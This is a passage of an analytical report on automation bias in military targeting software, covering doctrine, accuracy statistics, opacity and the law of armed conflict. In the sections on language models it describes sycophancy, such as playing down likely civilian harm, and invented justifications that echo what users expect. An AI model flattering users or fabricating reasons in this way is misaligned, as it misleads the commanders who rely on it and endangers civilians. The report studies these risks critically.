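# Automation bias and what commanders must know about the accuracy of targeting systems

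## How targeting software enters the decision to strike

Targeting is how armed forces choose what to attack, in what order and by what means. A target can be a building, a vehicle, an organisation or a person. Intelligence analysts study the enemy, targeting specialists assemble the case for each attack, weapons specialists estimate its effects, lawyers advise, and a commander decides. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting*, treats this work as a command function that the commander must oversee and that belongs to no single specialty.

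Computers have helped with targeting for decades. More recently, armed forces have turned to machine learning, in which a program derives rules from examples, to find targets, rank them and suggest how to strike them. A decision-support system is software that gives people analyses, predictions or recommendations and leaves the decision to them. An autonomous weapon system selects and engages targets without further human action once someone has activated it.

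The main attraction of decision support is speed. *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, a 2024 report that the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) commissioned from the researcher Arthur Holland Michel, cites estimates that finding and analysing a target could take minutes instead of hours, or seconds instead of minutes.

### From sensor data to damage assessment

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes the American targeting process in detail, and NATO uses a similar cycle. For example, an armed force might suspect that the enemy keeps rockets in a warehouse on the edge of a town.

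Intelligence analysts receive drone video, satellite images and intercepted calls. Detection is when one of them notices something that deserves a closer look, such as lorries arriving at a building at night. Identification takes longer. The analysts compare their sources to establish that the building holds rockets rather than flour, and they determine its exact position.

If the case holds up, a targeting specialist opens an electronic folder for the warehouse and fills it with imagery, intelligence and legal information. If the commander sees a high risk that the analysts are wrong about the warehouse or that civilians also use it, outside intelligence agencies may vet the file. Vetting is optional because the agencies could not examine every target, and the commander can proceed despite their doubts. A validation board then checks that an attack would serve the commander's objectives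 and comply with the law of war and the rules of engagement, which are the military's own orders on when it may use force. Staff also keep a no-strike list of hospitals, schools and other protected sites. Once the board validates the warehouse, a subordinate command can nominate it for attack in a given period.

Weapons specialists work out which munition would destroy the building and how many it would take. Trained staff estimate the collateral damage, meaning the harm to nearby civilians and their property. The legal adviser should be available at every stage. Where civilians may die, the Joint Chiefs do not allow the decision to rest solely on a "mechanistic or numeric process". The commander approves, changes or rejects the list of targets. Before the strike, the crew and its controllers check again that the target matches the description in the target folder. Afterwards, analysts assess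 the damage and say whether a second strike is necessary.

All this assumes that the staff have time. If a rocket launcher drives out of the warehouse, they switch from deliberate targeting to dynamic targeting, which deals with targets that turn up too late to be included in the plan. American doctrine divides it into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The general standards stay the same, but the staff may know much less about the target before they attack. An aircraft that carries both sensors and weapons can complete all six steps by itself, with a much shorter approval process. Software that saves minutes is most useful in dynamic targeting, when its users also have the least time to check it.

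### Where the software acts, and who sees its output

According to HCSS (2025), a research institute in The Hague, militaries often use AI-based decision support to identify people and objects, match weapons to targets and estimate collateral damage. Software can contribute at almost every step of the decision to strike.

| Step | What software can contribute | Who usually works with the output |
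|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | Gathers and sorts video, images and intercepts | Intelligence analyst |
| Detection | Marks objects or unusual activity | Intelligence analyst or sensor operator |
| Identification | Classifies an object, or links a person to an armed group through their contacts | Intelligence analyst |
| Nomination | Ranks candidates and compiles target folders | Targeting specialist |
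| Legal and collateral-damage review | Pairs weapons with targets and estimates the harm | Weapons specialist, legal adviser, commander |
| Approval | Compares courses of action | Commander and staff |
| Strike | Passes on orders and live information about positions | Operator or aircrew |
| Damage assessment | Collates reports and updates databases | Assessment analyst |

The commander enters the targeting process late. Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang (2024), in *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, cite an estimate that intelligence personnel do 85 to 90 per cent of the work of targeting, so most contact with the software probably happens well below the person who approves the attack. Several people have usually handled the information before it reaches the commander. Under the American procedure, targeting staff condense each target folder into a brief, and planners then present a summary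 of the resulting plan.

*AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, describes a hypothetical strike decision made with a modern system. Analysts ask the system for targets and receive a ranked list, with a confidence level, sources and a collateral-damage estimate for each entry. A targeting analyst picks one and asks for strike options. New intelligence suggests that the target is about to move, so the analyst asks for options that use only the aircraft already overhead. The system proposes a munition with a larger blast radius and revises its estimate of the harm. The commander and the legal officer then weigh the risk of losing the target against the added risk to civilians. The scenario is plausible, and the people in it have a real decision to make, but they rely on software to rank the target, propose the weapon and estimate the casualties.

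### Rules, classifiers and language models

Decision support systems can work in very different ways, so checking each one is a different task for the user.

The oldest kind of targeting software follows rules that people wrote. Nadibaidze and colleagues give the example of a program that calculates an aircraft's range from its fuel and speed. The same input always yields the same output. The program can be wrong, because a rule may not fit the situation or someone may have entered the wrong fuel level, but a specialist can usually trace the error. Such programs only suit narrow tasks, because nobody can write rules for everything that might distinguish a fighter from a civilian.

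Machine-learning classifiers avoid this problem by learning from examples. Developers give the program many images that people have labelled "missile", and it builds a statistical model of what those images have in common. In use, it reports how closely a new object matches that model, and a lorry loaded with drainpipes may also match well. The ICRC warns that such systems are more prone to fail in ways that testers did not anticipate, and that an enemy who changes behaviour or tries to deceive them can quickly make the training data obsolete. Users also find it harder to see the assumptions behind an output, because the program formed them itself.

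Language models, the newest of these tools, generate text from patterns learned from very large collections of writing. A staff can use them to summarise intelligence reports or answer questions about the reports. In a memo, Rosen and Anderson-Samways note that Anthropic's model Claude is reportedly part of the Maven Smart System, the American military's targeting and intelligence software. A bad summary is hard to spot because it can read smoothly even when it omits the one report that contradicts the rest, and an officer who has not seen the originals has nothing to compare it with. Rosen and Anderson-Samways also discuss sycophancy, the tendency of these models to give users the answer they seem to want, for instance by playing down likely civilian harm. Researchers have observed sycophancy in experiments, but Rosen and Anderson-Samways present it as a plausible danger in military use,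 without a documented case.

The type of output targeting software produces matters as much as how the software works. Nadibaidze and colleagues distinguish descriptive, predictive and prescriptive systems, though one product may do all three. "This is an armoured vehicle" is a description, and an analyst can check it against the image. The ICRC contrasts it with an output that gives 85 per cent confidence that the vehicle is an enemy tank, classifies it as a threat and recommends long-range artillery. That output combines an identification, a judgement about danger and a choice of weapon, which used to be separate tasks, often done by different people. An officer who doubts one part may have no way to question it separately, and then has to decide whether to trust the system as a whole.

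### When approval becomes a formality

With decision-support software, unlike an autonomous weapon, a person decides on each attack. How much this difference matters in practice depends on what that person does. An officer who has to clear 120 recommendations in an hour has thirty seconds for each, which may be enough time to notice that a target is next to a hospital but not to re-examine the intelligence behind the recommendation. If the officer approves nearly everything, the attacks are nearly the same as if the software had chosen them.

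Nadibaidze and colleagues point to research on autonomous weapons which found that having a human "in the loop" does not guarantee the quality of that person's involvement. They fear that people could become "rubber stamps", especially in fast-moving combat. *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, calls for the United States to field autonomous systems faster, but also argues that the definition of an autonomous weapon should cover software that picks targets and directs drones to them. The American definition covers systems that can "select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator", and that wording is not limited to aircraft or munitions. The phrase by itself also sets no minimum for what an intervention must involve, so a click would count.

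The two kinds of system still differ, because a person who approves a list can stop, ask for the video or refuse, and someone with more time might well do so. Supporters of decision support also argue that it lets staff consider more information than they could read unaided, which should help with the duty to verify targets. Much then depends on whether a force uses the time it saves to examine each target more closely or to attack more targets.

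### Automation bias and its opposite

Psychologists have a vocabulary for how people use automated advice. Automation bias means relying on an automated output more than its reliability warrants. It produces two kinds of error:

- An error of commission is acting on a wrong recommendation. An analyst nominates a house because the software has labelled it an arms store, although the drone video on the next screen shows a family moving in.
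- An error of omission is failing to act or notice because the automation gave no alert. An operator misses an ambulance pulling up beside the target, because the program that marks protected vehicles has not marked it.

People can also rely on an automated output less than its reliability warrants, which is called algorithm aversion. For example, a targeting officer who once saw the software mistake a tractor for a launcher might ignore its correct warning that a building is a clinic. A force should want calibrated reliance, which means following a system's advice to the degree that its accuracy in the case at hand justifies. A commander might then accept the software's tank detections in open desert, where it has tested well, but order a second look at the same detections in a town, where nobody has tested it.

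All of these terms compare behaviour with a standard. Accepting a recommendation is not a sign of bias if the recommendation deserved acceptance, and even a good system will sometimes lead a sensible user into a mistake. To show automation bias, an investigator has to know roughly how reliable the output was and what the person could have learned from other sources. Researchers can control both in a laboratory, but people investigating an air strike often have neither piece of information.

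The ICRC expects automation bias to be worse when a system's output fits what the user already believed. Analysts looking at the warehouse already suspect that it holds rockets, so they are unlikely to check the output closely if it supports that suspicion.

### How deference builds up along the chain

A commander is usually further from the targeting system than the single operator at a screen described in most discussions of automation bias. The commander relies on a targeting officer, who relies on an analyst, who relies on the system, and each person has some reason to think that somebody else has checked.

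If three people independently review a faulty recommendation, and each has an even chance of catching the fault, it will get past all three one time in eight. If the second and third assume that the first has checked properly and do no checking of their own, it will get past one time in two, but the file will show the same three approvals.

Uncertainty can also be lost as a recommendation moves up the chain of command, even when nobody lies. An analyst sees "85 per cent", but the target may appear as "probable rocket store" in the brief and simply as "rocket store" in the summary of the plan. The legal adviser may then give sound advice on whether the force may attack a rocket store without learning that the label came from a classifier.

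In 2018, the Joint Chiefs warned of a similar problem with weather data. Data that pass automatically between machines could reach users who do not understand their weaknesses or know whether a forecaster has reviewed them, and targeting decisions could then rest on wrong or expired information. Yet in the same appendix, the Joint Chiefs told commanders to automate the steps of targeting where possible. They also asked commanders to consult experts about whether automated data suit the purpose, but this helps only if someone in the chain remembers that the data were automated.

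The commander who is responsible for an attack may never have used the system that proposed it. What must that commander know about the system's accuracy and limits before acting on its output? Do commanders, and the staff they depend on, actually check the system?

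## What an accuracy figure tells a commander, and what an opaque system hides

Suppose a staff officer tells a commander that the targeting system is 90 per cent accurate. The officer might mean that it finds 90 per cent of the enemy's fighters, that it passes over 90 per cent of civilians, or that 90 per cent of the people on its target list are fighters. A system can be 90 per cent accurate in both of the first two senses and still produce a list of mostly civilians.

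### Four numbers behind one percentage

It takes several numbers to describe how well a system picks out targets:

- Precision is the share of flagged targets that truly are what the system labels them.
- The false-positive rate is the share of people or objects flagged as targets among all those that are not targets.
- The rate of missed targets is the share of true targets that the system fails to flag.
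- The base rate is the share of true targets in everything the system examines.

"Precision" can cause confusion because soldiers usually use the word about weapons. The Lieber Institute's *Warification and the Illusion of Precision* points out that a strike can technically be "precise" if it hits its intended target. A missile that lands within a metre of its aim point is precise in this sense even if it hits a civilian's house. Statistical precision is the share of targets on a system's list that belong there.

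In a hypothetical city of 1,000,000 people, 2 per cent are fighters. A system examines everyone and flags 90 per cent of the fighters and 10 per cent of the civilians.

| | Fighters | Civilians | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 18,000 | 98,000 | 116,000 |
| Not flagged | 2,000 | 882,000 | 884,000 |
| Total | 20,000 | 980,000 | 1,000,000 |

Only 18,000 of the 116,000 flagged people are fighters, so the precision is about 15.5 per cent. It is this low because the base rate is low. The city has 49 civilians for every fighter, so wrongly flagging 10 per cent of civilians produces far more flags than correctly flagging 90 per cent of fighters. The system still classifies 900,000 of the 1,000,000 people correctly, and its manufacturer could truthfully call it 90 per cent accurate. A program that never flagged anyone would be 98 per cent accurate by the same measure.

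Another system might find the same 18,000 fighters with a precision of 90 per cent. It would flag 20,000 people, of whom 2,000 would be civilians. Its false-positive rate would be about 0.2 per cent, roughly a fiftieth of the first system's. A briefing officer could describe both systems as "90 per cent accurate", although the first wrongly flags 98,000 civilians and the second 2,000. Precision alone is not enough either. A system that flagged only ten people in the whole city, nine of them fighters, would also have 90 per cent precision but would miss nearly every fighter.

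Precision also changes when staff use the same system in a different place. If they run the original system, with the same error rates, on 1,000 people in a camp where half are fighters, it flags 450 fighters and 50 civilians, a precision of 90 per cent. A precision figure therefore means little without a description of the population it applies to.

Critics of mass surveillance have long made this point. In *Terrorists, Data Mining, and the Base Rate Fallacy*, Schneier (2006) presented a calculation for a search of the whole American population, assuming 1,000 terrorists among 300 million people. A system that found 40 per cent of the terrorists and wrongly flagged only 0.01 per cent of everyone else would produce 400 correct flags and about 30,000 false ones.

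A real system, SKYNET, raised the same problem a decade later. The U.S. National Security Agency (NSA) used it to estimate from phone records, travel patterns and other data how likely people in Pakistan were to be terrorists. Leaked slides from 2012 gave false-positive rates of 0.008 per cent and 0.18 per cent in different tests. The agency was using about 55 million people's phone records. Nextgov's *Did NSA's Terrorist-Hunting SKYNET Computer Target Innocents?* (2016) reported that at the higher rate, SKYNET could mislabel about 99,000 of them as terrorists. At the lower rate, it would still mislabel 4,400. One person SKYNET flagged was Ahmad Zaidan, Al Jazeera's bureau chief in Islamabad, who often travelled to conflict areas to report.

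However, these totals assume that the NSA applied the classifier to all 55 million people. The computer scientist George Danezis, quoted in Boing Boing (2016), noticed that one slide mentioned an additional filter but gave no error rates. If the agency ran SKYNET only on people it already had good reason to suspect, far fewer of its flags would be false. ZME Science added that nobody outside the agency knew whether analysts reviewed the results by hand. The slides are good evidence that a tiny false-positive rate can still mean thousands of false flags, but they do not show how many people the NSA misidentified.

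### When the system and the analyst disagree

In most targeting work, a person also forms a view. Suppose an analyst and a system each decide whether a vehicle is a rocket launcher, and that beforehand it is equally likely to be one or not. The system is right with probability s and the analyst with probability h. Their errors are independent, meaning that the system is no more likely to be wrong about a vehicle when the analyst is wrong about it.

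If they disagree, exactly one of them is right. The probability that only the system is right is s(1 − h), and the probability that only the analyst is right is h(1 − s). When they disagree, the odds that the system is right are therefore:

s(1 − h) to h(1 − s)

If s is 0.9 and h is 0.8, then out of 100 vehicles they will, on average, both be right on 72 and both be wrong on 2. The system alone will be right on 18, and the analyst alone on 8. That makes 26 disagreements, and the system is right in about 69 per cent of them. An analyst who cannot get any more information and wants to be right as often as possible should defer to the system whenever they disagree.

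If the system's accuracy in the field falls to 0.7, only the system will be right about 14 vehicles, and only the analyst will be right about 24. The system will then be right in about 37 per cent of disagreements, so the analyst should stop deferring to it.

These figures show why following wrong advice does not by itself prove automation bias. In every 100 cases, an analyst who always defers to the more accurate system will abandon eight correct judgements but correct 18 of their own mistakes.

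The right policy also depends on how accurate the system is in the field. Analysts who learn to defer to the system during training, when it is right 90 per cent of the time, may well keep deferring after its accuracy has fallen to 70 per cent. The same deference is then automation bias, and they may have no way to notice.

The formula identifies which answer is more likely to be right, but it doesn't determine whether to attack. A 69 per cent chance may be enough to send a drone for a closer look, but how sure an attacker must be before using force is a legal question.

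The odds of 18 to 8 in the system's favour also assume that both answers are equally likely. In the imaginary city, civilians outnumber fighters by 49 to 1. Suppose the system labels a man there a fighter and the analyst, who is right about 80 per cent of fighters and 80 per cent of civilians, believes he is a civilian. The chance that the system is right is then about 4 per cent.

Independent errors are hard to guarantee. An analyst and a system that examine the same blurred image will tend to make mistakes about the same vehicles, and an analyst who sees the system's answer first may be influenced by it. Suppose their accuracies are still 0.8 and 0.9, but they are both wrong about 8 vehicles in 100 instead of 2. They then disagree about only 14 vehicles, and the system is right about 12 of those, or 86 per cent instead of 69. Calculating the odds that the system is right in a disagreement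 therefore requires measuring how often both are wrong together, as well as how accurate each is.

Correlated errors do the most damage when the analyst and the system agree. If their errors are independent, about 97 per cent of the answers they agree on are right. If both are wrong in the same eight cases out of 100, that falls to about 91 per cent, and the proportion of wrong answers more than triples. A commander might take the analyst's agreement as independent confirmation when it largely repeats the system's judgement.

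### Why a test result may not hold in the field

All these calculations need the system's accuracy in the field, but a commander usually has a figure from a test, and the difference can be large. *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* (Tucker, 2021) describes an experimental target-recognition program that the U.S. Air Force tested. The program performed well on data from a sensor that looked for a single missile at an oblique angle. When the Air Force gave it data from a different sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly above, it was right about 25 per cent of the time. Major General Daniel Simpson, who described the test, blamed the training data. His figures were approximate and came from a public talk, so they are weak evidence of how often such failures happen, but they do show that a change that would barely trouble a human analyst can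 sharply reduce a classifier's accuracy.

Terrain can have a similar effect. *AI for Military Decision-Making* (Probasco, Toner and colleagues, 2025), a paper from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), gives the example of software that finds flooded buildings in overhead images. A model trained on Houston would not necessarily work in Russia or Germany, where the landscape is different. The American Maven system's training data emphasise deserts, according to *Maven, a system that analyzes satellite data to identify targets*, and the system does worse elsewhere. Maven's accuracy also fell by more than half in conditions such as bad weather or poor visibility, according to Pentagon data cited by Air Force Times.

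Collecting more varied data is one solution, but it is harder for armed forces than for most organisations. Car companies can film as many pedestrians as they like, whereas armed forces struggle to get pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from every angle. Developers sometimes use artificial images instead. Probasco and colleagues consider simulated data useful when developers understand the physics and can test the simulation, as with missiles or tanks, but much less reliable for human behaviour.

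The enemy's behavior also affects how well the system works. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian company that makes semi-autonomous drones, told Military Times that automatic targeting captures less than half of the targets at the front because they are all camouflaged. He expected it to work better in a large offensive against unconcealed targets. Camouflage mostly causes missed targets, but an enemy who moves among civilians or uses civilian vehicles can also increase the number of false flags, because civilians then more closely match the patterns the system uses to identify fighters.

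Old data can cause an error even when the classifier works. Völkerrechtsblog, a blog on international law, cites press reports that American investigators traced a 2026 missile strike on a girls' school in Minab, Iran, to outdated data that identified the site as a military base. A test of image recognition would not have revealed such a problem. The commander needs to know when someone last checked the information about each target, as well as how good the software is.

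Test scores can also be wrong because testers don't always know the right answers. They can park a tank in a field and see whether the system finds it, but it is much harder to establish who secretly belongs to an armed group. The Hacker News' *NSA's Top-Secret SKYNET May Be Killing Thousands of Innocent Civilians With Drones* (2016) reports that Patrick Ball, a statistician who has worked on human rights data, pointed out that there were very few "known terrorists" with whom to train and test the model. Testers normally keep some cases out of the training data to use for testing. Ball said that if the NSA had tested SKYNET on the cases it learned from, the results would be far too optimistic.

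In war, the "right answers" used to test a targeting system are often the judgements of intelligence analysts. A high score then means the system agrees with the analysts, including where they are wrong. If they routinely mistake armed guards for fighters, a system that learns the same mistake will score higher than one that identifies the guards correctly.

Another problem is that small tests are weak evidence of accuracy. Suppose a unit tries the system on ten local targets and it gets nine right, matching the 90 per cent in the brochure. A system that is right only 70 per cent of the time would get at least nine out of ten right in about one trial in seven, and at that accuracy the analyst in the earlier example should not defer to it.

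Many systems display a confidence score for each output. A score of 90 per cent is only trustworthy if about 90 per cent of the outputs with that score are correct. The Air Force program reported 90 per cent confidence but was correct about a quarter of the time. In his report for the ICRC, Holland Michel calls such scores an imperfect metric because they reflect how closely something matches patterns the system has encountered before.

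The wording of a score can help or mislead. *Not Oracles of the Battlefield* (Probasco, Burtell and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the CSET paper, contrasts two ways to present a prediction. A system could display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases in which analysts observed certain indicators. The second wording is better because it prompts the user to ask how many cases there were and whether they resembled the present one, though it does not make the underlying figure more accurate.

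### How opacity hides an error

A system is opaque when its user cannot see why it produced a given output or when it is likely to fail. Opacity is not always a reason to reject a system. Most soldiers could not explain how a satellite navigation receiver works, but they can reasonably rely on it if it has performed well under the same conditions. When conditions have changed or nobody has measured the system's performance, the user has to judge the individual output, and an opaque system provides very little information for doing so.

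A system's correct and incorrect outputs can look the same. A human analyst who is guessing may hesitate, or admit that the only photograph is poor, but a classifier draws the same box around a real launcher and a lorry full of drainpipes, perhaps with similar confidence scores. Holland Michel warns that users may be unable to detect errors even if they want to, and that an enemy can manipulate a machine-learning system without its operators noticing.

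This is less of a problem when the task is narrow. Cropsey, a U.S. Air Force officer quoted in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI*, argues that in restricted uses people can still have a fairly good idea of what the results should look like and can second-guess the system. An officer can see on a map that a proposed flight path crosses a mountain, but has no comparable way to see that a man's phone contacts do not make him a fighter.

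A user may also be unable to see which data an output depends on. The ICRC's *The risks and inefficacies of AI systems in military targeting support* (2024), a blog post, warns that AI brings uncertainty about where data came from and how reliable the resulting information is. For example, a system might link two men because their phones were often in contact. This assumes that each man was the only user of his phone and that frequent calls indicate membership of the same group, but the men might be cousins, or one might sell the other vegetables. An analyst can raise these possibilities if the system shows the call records, but might not know that the link is based on calls if it shows only "associate of known commander".

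A target's displayed location can hide similar weaknesses. Holland Michel cites a Human Rights Watch report that, early in the Iraq war, American forces often located targets with coordinates accurate only to within 100 metres. On a digital map, such a position can appear as a single point over one building. The absence of a warning can be just as misleading, because if a drone's camera cannot see through a roof, an empty "civilians detected" box doesn't show whether civilians are inside.

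Finally, opacity can make one source look like several. Suppose an intercepted call suggests that a warehouse contains rockets. An intelligence officer writes a report about the call, and an algorithm uses both to raise the warehouse's threat score. The target folder now contains an intercept, a report and a high score, which seem to support each other, but all three come from the same call. Probasco and colleagues describe a related problem, in which one sensor floods the data stream for an area and both people and computers rely on it too heavily.

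A staff that cannot trace its sources could count the same evidence twice and mistake a 50 per cent chance for a 90 per cent one. Suppose there is initially a 10 per cent chance that the warehouse is a rocket store, and that a source would flag 90 per cent of real rocket stores and 10 per cent of other warehouses. If that source flags the warehouse, the probability rises to 50 per cent. If a second, independent source of the same quality also flags it, the probability rises to 90 per cent. But if the second source merely repeats the first, the probability stays at 50 per cent.

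The attacker may never discover these errors, because after a strike it often has no access to the site and no independent way to find out who was there. Holland Michel also warns that biases can grow if targeting data from a biased system are used in later predictions. A man wrongly listed as a fighter could make his friends look more suspicious, and if they were then listed too, that could seem to confirm that he belonged on the list.

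An explanation of each output might help if it accurately describes how the system reached that output. Whether explanations improve people's decisions has to be tested in experiments.

### What language models add

American forces already use chatbot-style tools for intelligence analysis and decision support, according to a notice from CSET, *Phase two of military AI has arrived* (2025). They raise all the problems that classifiers do, and several others.

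A language model's output can be fluent, confident and false. Probasco and colleagues also warn that it can include invented justifications for a recommendation. The stated reasons tend to match what the user expects, regardless of what produced the recommendation, and research has found that such explanations can make people more likely to accept wrong advice. An invented explanation is worse than none because it falsely reassures a careful officer who asks for reasons. Air Force Times reported in 2026 that the Claude model inside Maven drafts legal justifications for strikes. A well-written draft may save a lawyer time, but the quality of the writing is not evidence that the facts are right.

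Accuracy is also harder to define for a summary, which can leave out a crucial report even if every sentence in it is true. Probasco and colleagues argue that a tool that summarises reports for a trained intelligence officer would be unsuitable for a senior commander who lacks the background to spot missing indicators and invented facts. People are also tempted to use chatbots for tasks that nobody has tested, because a chatbot will produce a plausible answer to almost any question.

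Asking a system the same question again is not a reliable check. Holland Michel notes that machine-learning systems may give different outputs for the same or similar inputs, so a change in the answer can alert the user to a problem. Getting the same answer each time is much weaker evidence that it is correct, since the same gap in the model's data or training may have produced it every time.

Researchers are developing tests for language models in military roles, but the scores need careful reading. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) places models in simulated conflicts and measures how often they choose to strike purely civilian targets and, separately, infrastructure with both civilian and military uses. A model that often picks civilian targets in the simulation is a bad adviser, but one that never does might still fail in a real war, where the staff do not know for certain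 which buildings are civilian.

AI tools can also produce more than people can check. ThreatBeat's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* describes a U.S. Air Force exercise in which AI tools generated ten plans of attack in roughly eight seconds, while human staff took about 16 minutes to write three. Some of the AI's plans would not have worked. Checking each plan for one minute would take ten minutes, which is most of the time saved.

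### The facts a commander would need

Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) argues that states must demonstrate, in a way that others can understand and verify, that their use of targeting tools complies with the law, and that companies must give them the information to do so. A commander has a more immediate need for much of the same information. Few commanders will have time to study a test report before each attack, but their staff can prepare most of it in advance and update it when conditions change. It would include:

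- **The question the system answers.** "Looks like a launcher", "is a launcher" and "is a lawful target" are different claims.
- **Its error rates.** The commander needs the precision to expect at the local base rate, the false-positive rate and the share of targets missed, along with the number of test cases behind each figure.
- **How the testers knew the right answers.** They may have checked on the ground, or they may have relied on the opinions of other analysts.
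- **The test conditions.** These include the terrain, weather, sensors and enemy tactics, and any important differences from the present operation.
- **The meaning of the confidence score.** Someone should have compared it with actual error rates in similar conditions.
- **The accuracy of the staff without the system.** The commander also needs to know whether people and software tend to fail on the same cases.
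- **The evidence for this particular target.** This means the original sources, their age, and whether any of them repeat each other.
- **What a person has checked.** If a language model wrote a summary or a justification, someone should have compared it with the original reports.
- **Known failures since the system entered service.** A software update or a new enemy tactic may have made earlier results obsolete.

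## What the law of armed conflict requires a commander to know

No treaty requires a commander to learn a targeting system's precision, its false-positive rate or any other fact about it. The law of armed conflict, also called international humanitarian law, regulates how people attack. Its most detailed rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 supplement to the Geneva Conventions that more than 170 states have joined. The protocol's drafters had bombers, artillery and human informants in mind, so any duty to understand software has to follow from duties they wrote for other purposes.

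### The duties of an attacker

The Protocol allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Under Article 52, an object is a military objective if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A warehouse that held rockets in March may therefore be a civilian object in April. Civilians lose their protection from attack only while they take a direct part in hostilities, as the ICRC explains, so a baker who once helped to move a rocket launcher is not necessarily a lawful target now, even if a classifier recognises him correctly.

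Article 57 lists the precautions that an attacker must take. Those who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective. They must take all feasible precautions in choosing weapons and tactics to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. They must not launch an attack if they expect the civilian harm to be excessive compared with the military advantage, a rule known as proportionality. If it becomes apparent that the target is not military, or that the harm would be excessive, the attacker must cancel or suspend the attack. States generally take "feasible" to mean practicable in the circumstances, including military circumstances.

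Quéguiner (2006), in *Precautions under the law governing the conduct of hostilities*, explains that a careful attacker can make a mistake without breaching the duty to verify a target. But an attacker who is in doubt must look for more information, and one who bombs on mere suspicion violates the principle of distinction between civilians and combatants. Quéguiner's example is the American attempt to kill Iraqi leaders in 2003 by tracing their satellite phones. Finding a phone does not necessarily mean finding its owner, who may have given it to someone else.

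The duty also continues after the commander has approved an attack. On 14 April 1999, during the Kosovo war, NATO aircraft had already attacked a convoy several times when planners began to wonder why Yugoslav forces would travel in such a large group. They suspended the operation for more than 20 minutes and sent a slower aircraft to look. Its crew found civilian vehicles among the military ones, and NATO cancelled the remaining attacks. Quéguiner adds that aircrew and tank drivers have the same duty and cannot excuse themselves by saying the planners must have considered everything. By the same reasoning, an operator who sees a family enter the target building cannot assume the software has already counted them.

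Article 51 bans indiscriminate attacks. These include attacks that are not directed at a specific military objective, and attacks using a method or means that cannot be directed at one or whose effects cannot be limited as the Protocol requires. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) argues that an attacker cannot limit a capability's effects without being able to anticipate them. This argument is most convincing for a weapon that selects its own targets. If a pilot hits a house that software wrongly identified as an arms store, the attack was directed at a specific object, and the failure to verify is the more obvious breach. The argument is stronger if a force attacks everyone on a list that it knows to be mostly civilians.

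### How much doubt is too much

Under Article 50, if there is doubt whether a person is a civilian, the attacker must treat that person as one. Article 52 has a narrower presumption for objects, covering only places that normally serve civilian purposes, such as houses, schools and places of worship. If there is doubt whether the enemy is using such a place for military action, the attacker must presume that it is not.

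Neither article specifies how much doubt triggers the presumption. If the slightest doubt were enough, hardly any attack would be lawful. When the United Kingdom ratified the Protocol, it declared that Article 50's presumption applies only if substantial doubt remains after the commander has assessed the available information, but it did not quantify "substantial." Schmitt and Schauss (2019), in *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting*, reject the common idea that an attacker must reach one particular threshold of certainty, partly because targeting does not work that way in practice.

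A fixed threshold would also be easy to misuse. If the law required 90 per cent certainty, an officer could point to a classifier's confidence score of 90 per cent, although the classifier may be right far less than 90 per cent of the time when it gives that score. Because the law sets no number, the commander has the harder task of deciding whether the evidence as a whole justifies the attack.

Several states that often fight wars have not joined the Protocol, including the United States, Israel and Iran. They are still bound by customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider them obligatory. According to the ICRC, customary rules on the conduct of hostilities apply both to wars between states and to wars with armed groups. The United States accepts that it must distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid indiscriminate and disproportionate attacks and take feasible precautions.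 It has disputed parts of the ICRC's method for identifying customary rules, so it may not accept every rule in the ICRC's study.

The United States differs from the Protocol mainly in how it treats doubt. Until July 2023, the Pentagon denied in its *Law of War Manual* that customary law contained a presumption of civilian status. It then revised the manual to direct commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This brings American practice closer to the Protocol, but a person can still lose protection under the manual once the information "indicates" that he is a fighter, whereas Article 50 protects him as long as there is doubt. A commander might treat a flag from a targeting system as such an indication, but whether it is one depends on how reliable the flag is.

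### The reasonable commander

Courts judge an attack by what a reasonable commander would have concluded from the information available at the time. The standard goes back to the 1948 Nuremberg trial usually called the Hostages case. Lothar Rendulic, a German general, had retreated through northern Norway in 1944 and ordered his troops to evacuate the population and destroy the towns behind them, because he expected Soviet forces to pursue him. They did not, and the American judges thought the destruction had probably been unnecessary. But they acquitted him of this charge because he could honestly have concluded, from the situation as he saw it, that the destruction was urgent. They convicted him of other crimes.

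Lawyers call this principle the Rendulic rule. It protects commanders from being judged in hindsight, but it may not protect a commander who sincerely believed a faulty system. Rendulic's case concerned the destruction of property in a retreat, and later judges have examined more closely how an attacker used the available information.

In 2003 the Yugoslavia tribunal convicted Stanislav Galić, a Bosnian Serb general whose troops had sniped at and shelled civilians in besieged Sarajevo. To decide whether an attack was disproportionate, the judges considered what a reasonably well-informed person in the attacker's position, making reasonable use of the available information, would have expected. For attacks on individuals, they considered whether someone with the attacker's information could reasonably have believed the victim was a combatant.

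"Reasonable use" of information matters a great deal when a commander relies on software. Suppose the staff has a test report on its server showing that a system often mistakes water tanks for fuel tanks, and the commander approves a strike on a "fuel tank" without anyone opening the report. The commander sincerely believed the label, but the staff made poor use of the information it had. If no such report existed and the system had a good record in the area, the same belief might be reasonable.

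If most commanders come to approve most recommendations, a court applying the reasonable commander standard may find it difficult to call any one commander's approval unreasonable. Human Rights Watch fears that this could gradually lower the standard of civilian protection. In principle, a reasonable commander is not just a typical one, but judges are likely to hear about normal military practice from officers who followed it.

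### From verifying a target to understanding a system

Article 83 requires commanders and other military authorities who have responsibilities for applying the Protocol to be fully acquainted with its text. No treaty requires similar knowledge of machines, sets an accuracy threshold for targeting software, or uses the term "automation bias". A non-binding declaration on military AI that the United States launched in 2023 does mention automation bias.

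A duty to understand the system is therefore an inference. It has four premises:

1. People who plan or decide on an attack must do everything feasible to verify the target.
2. A source helps to verify a target only as far as it is reliable, so people who rely on a source need to know roughly how reliable it is.
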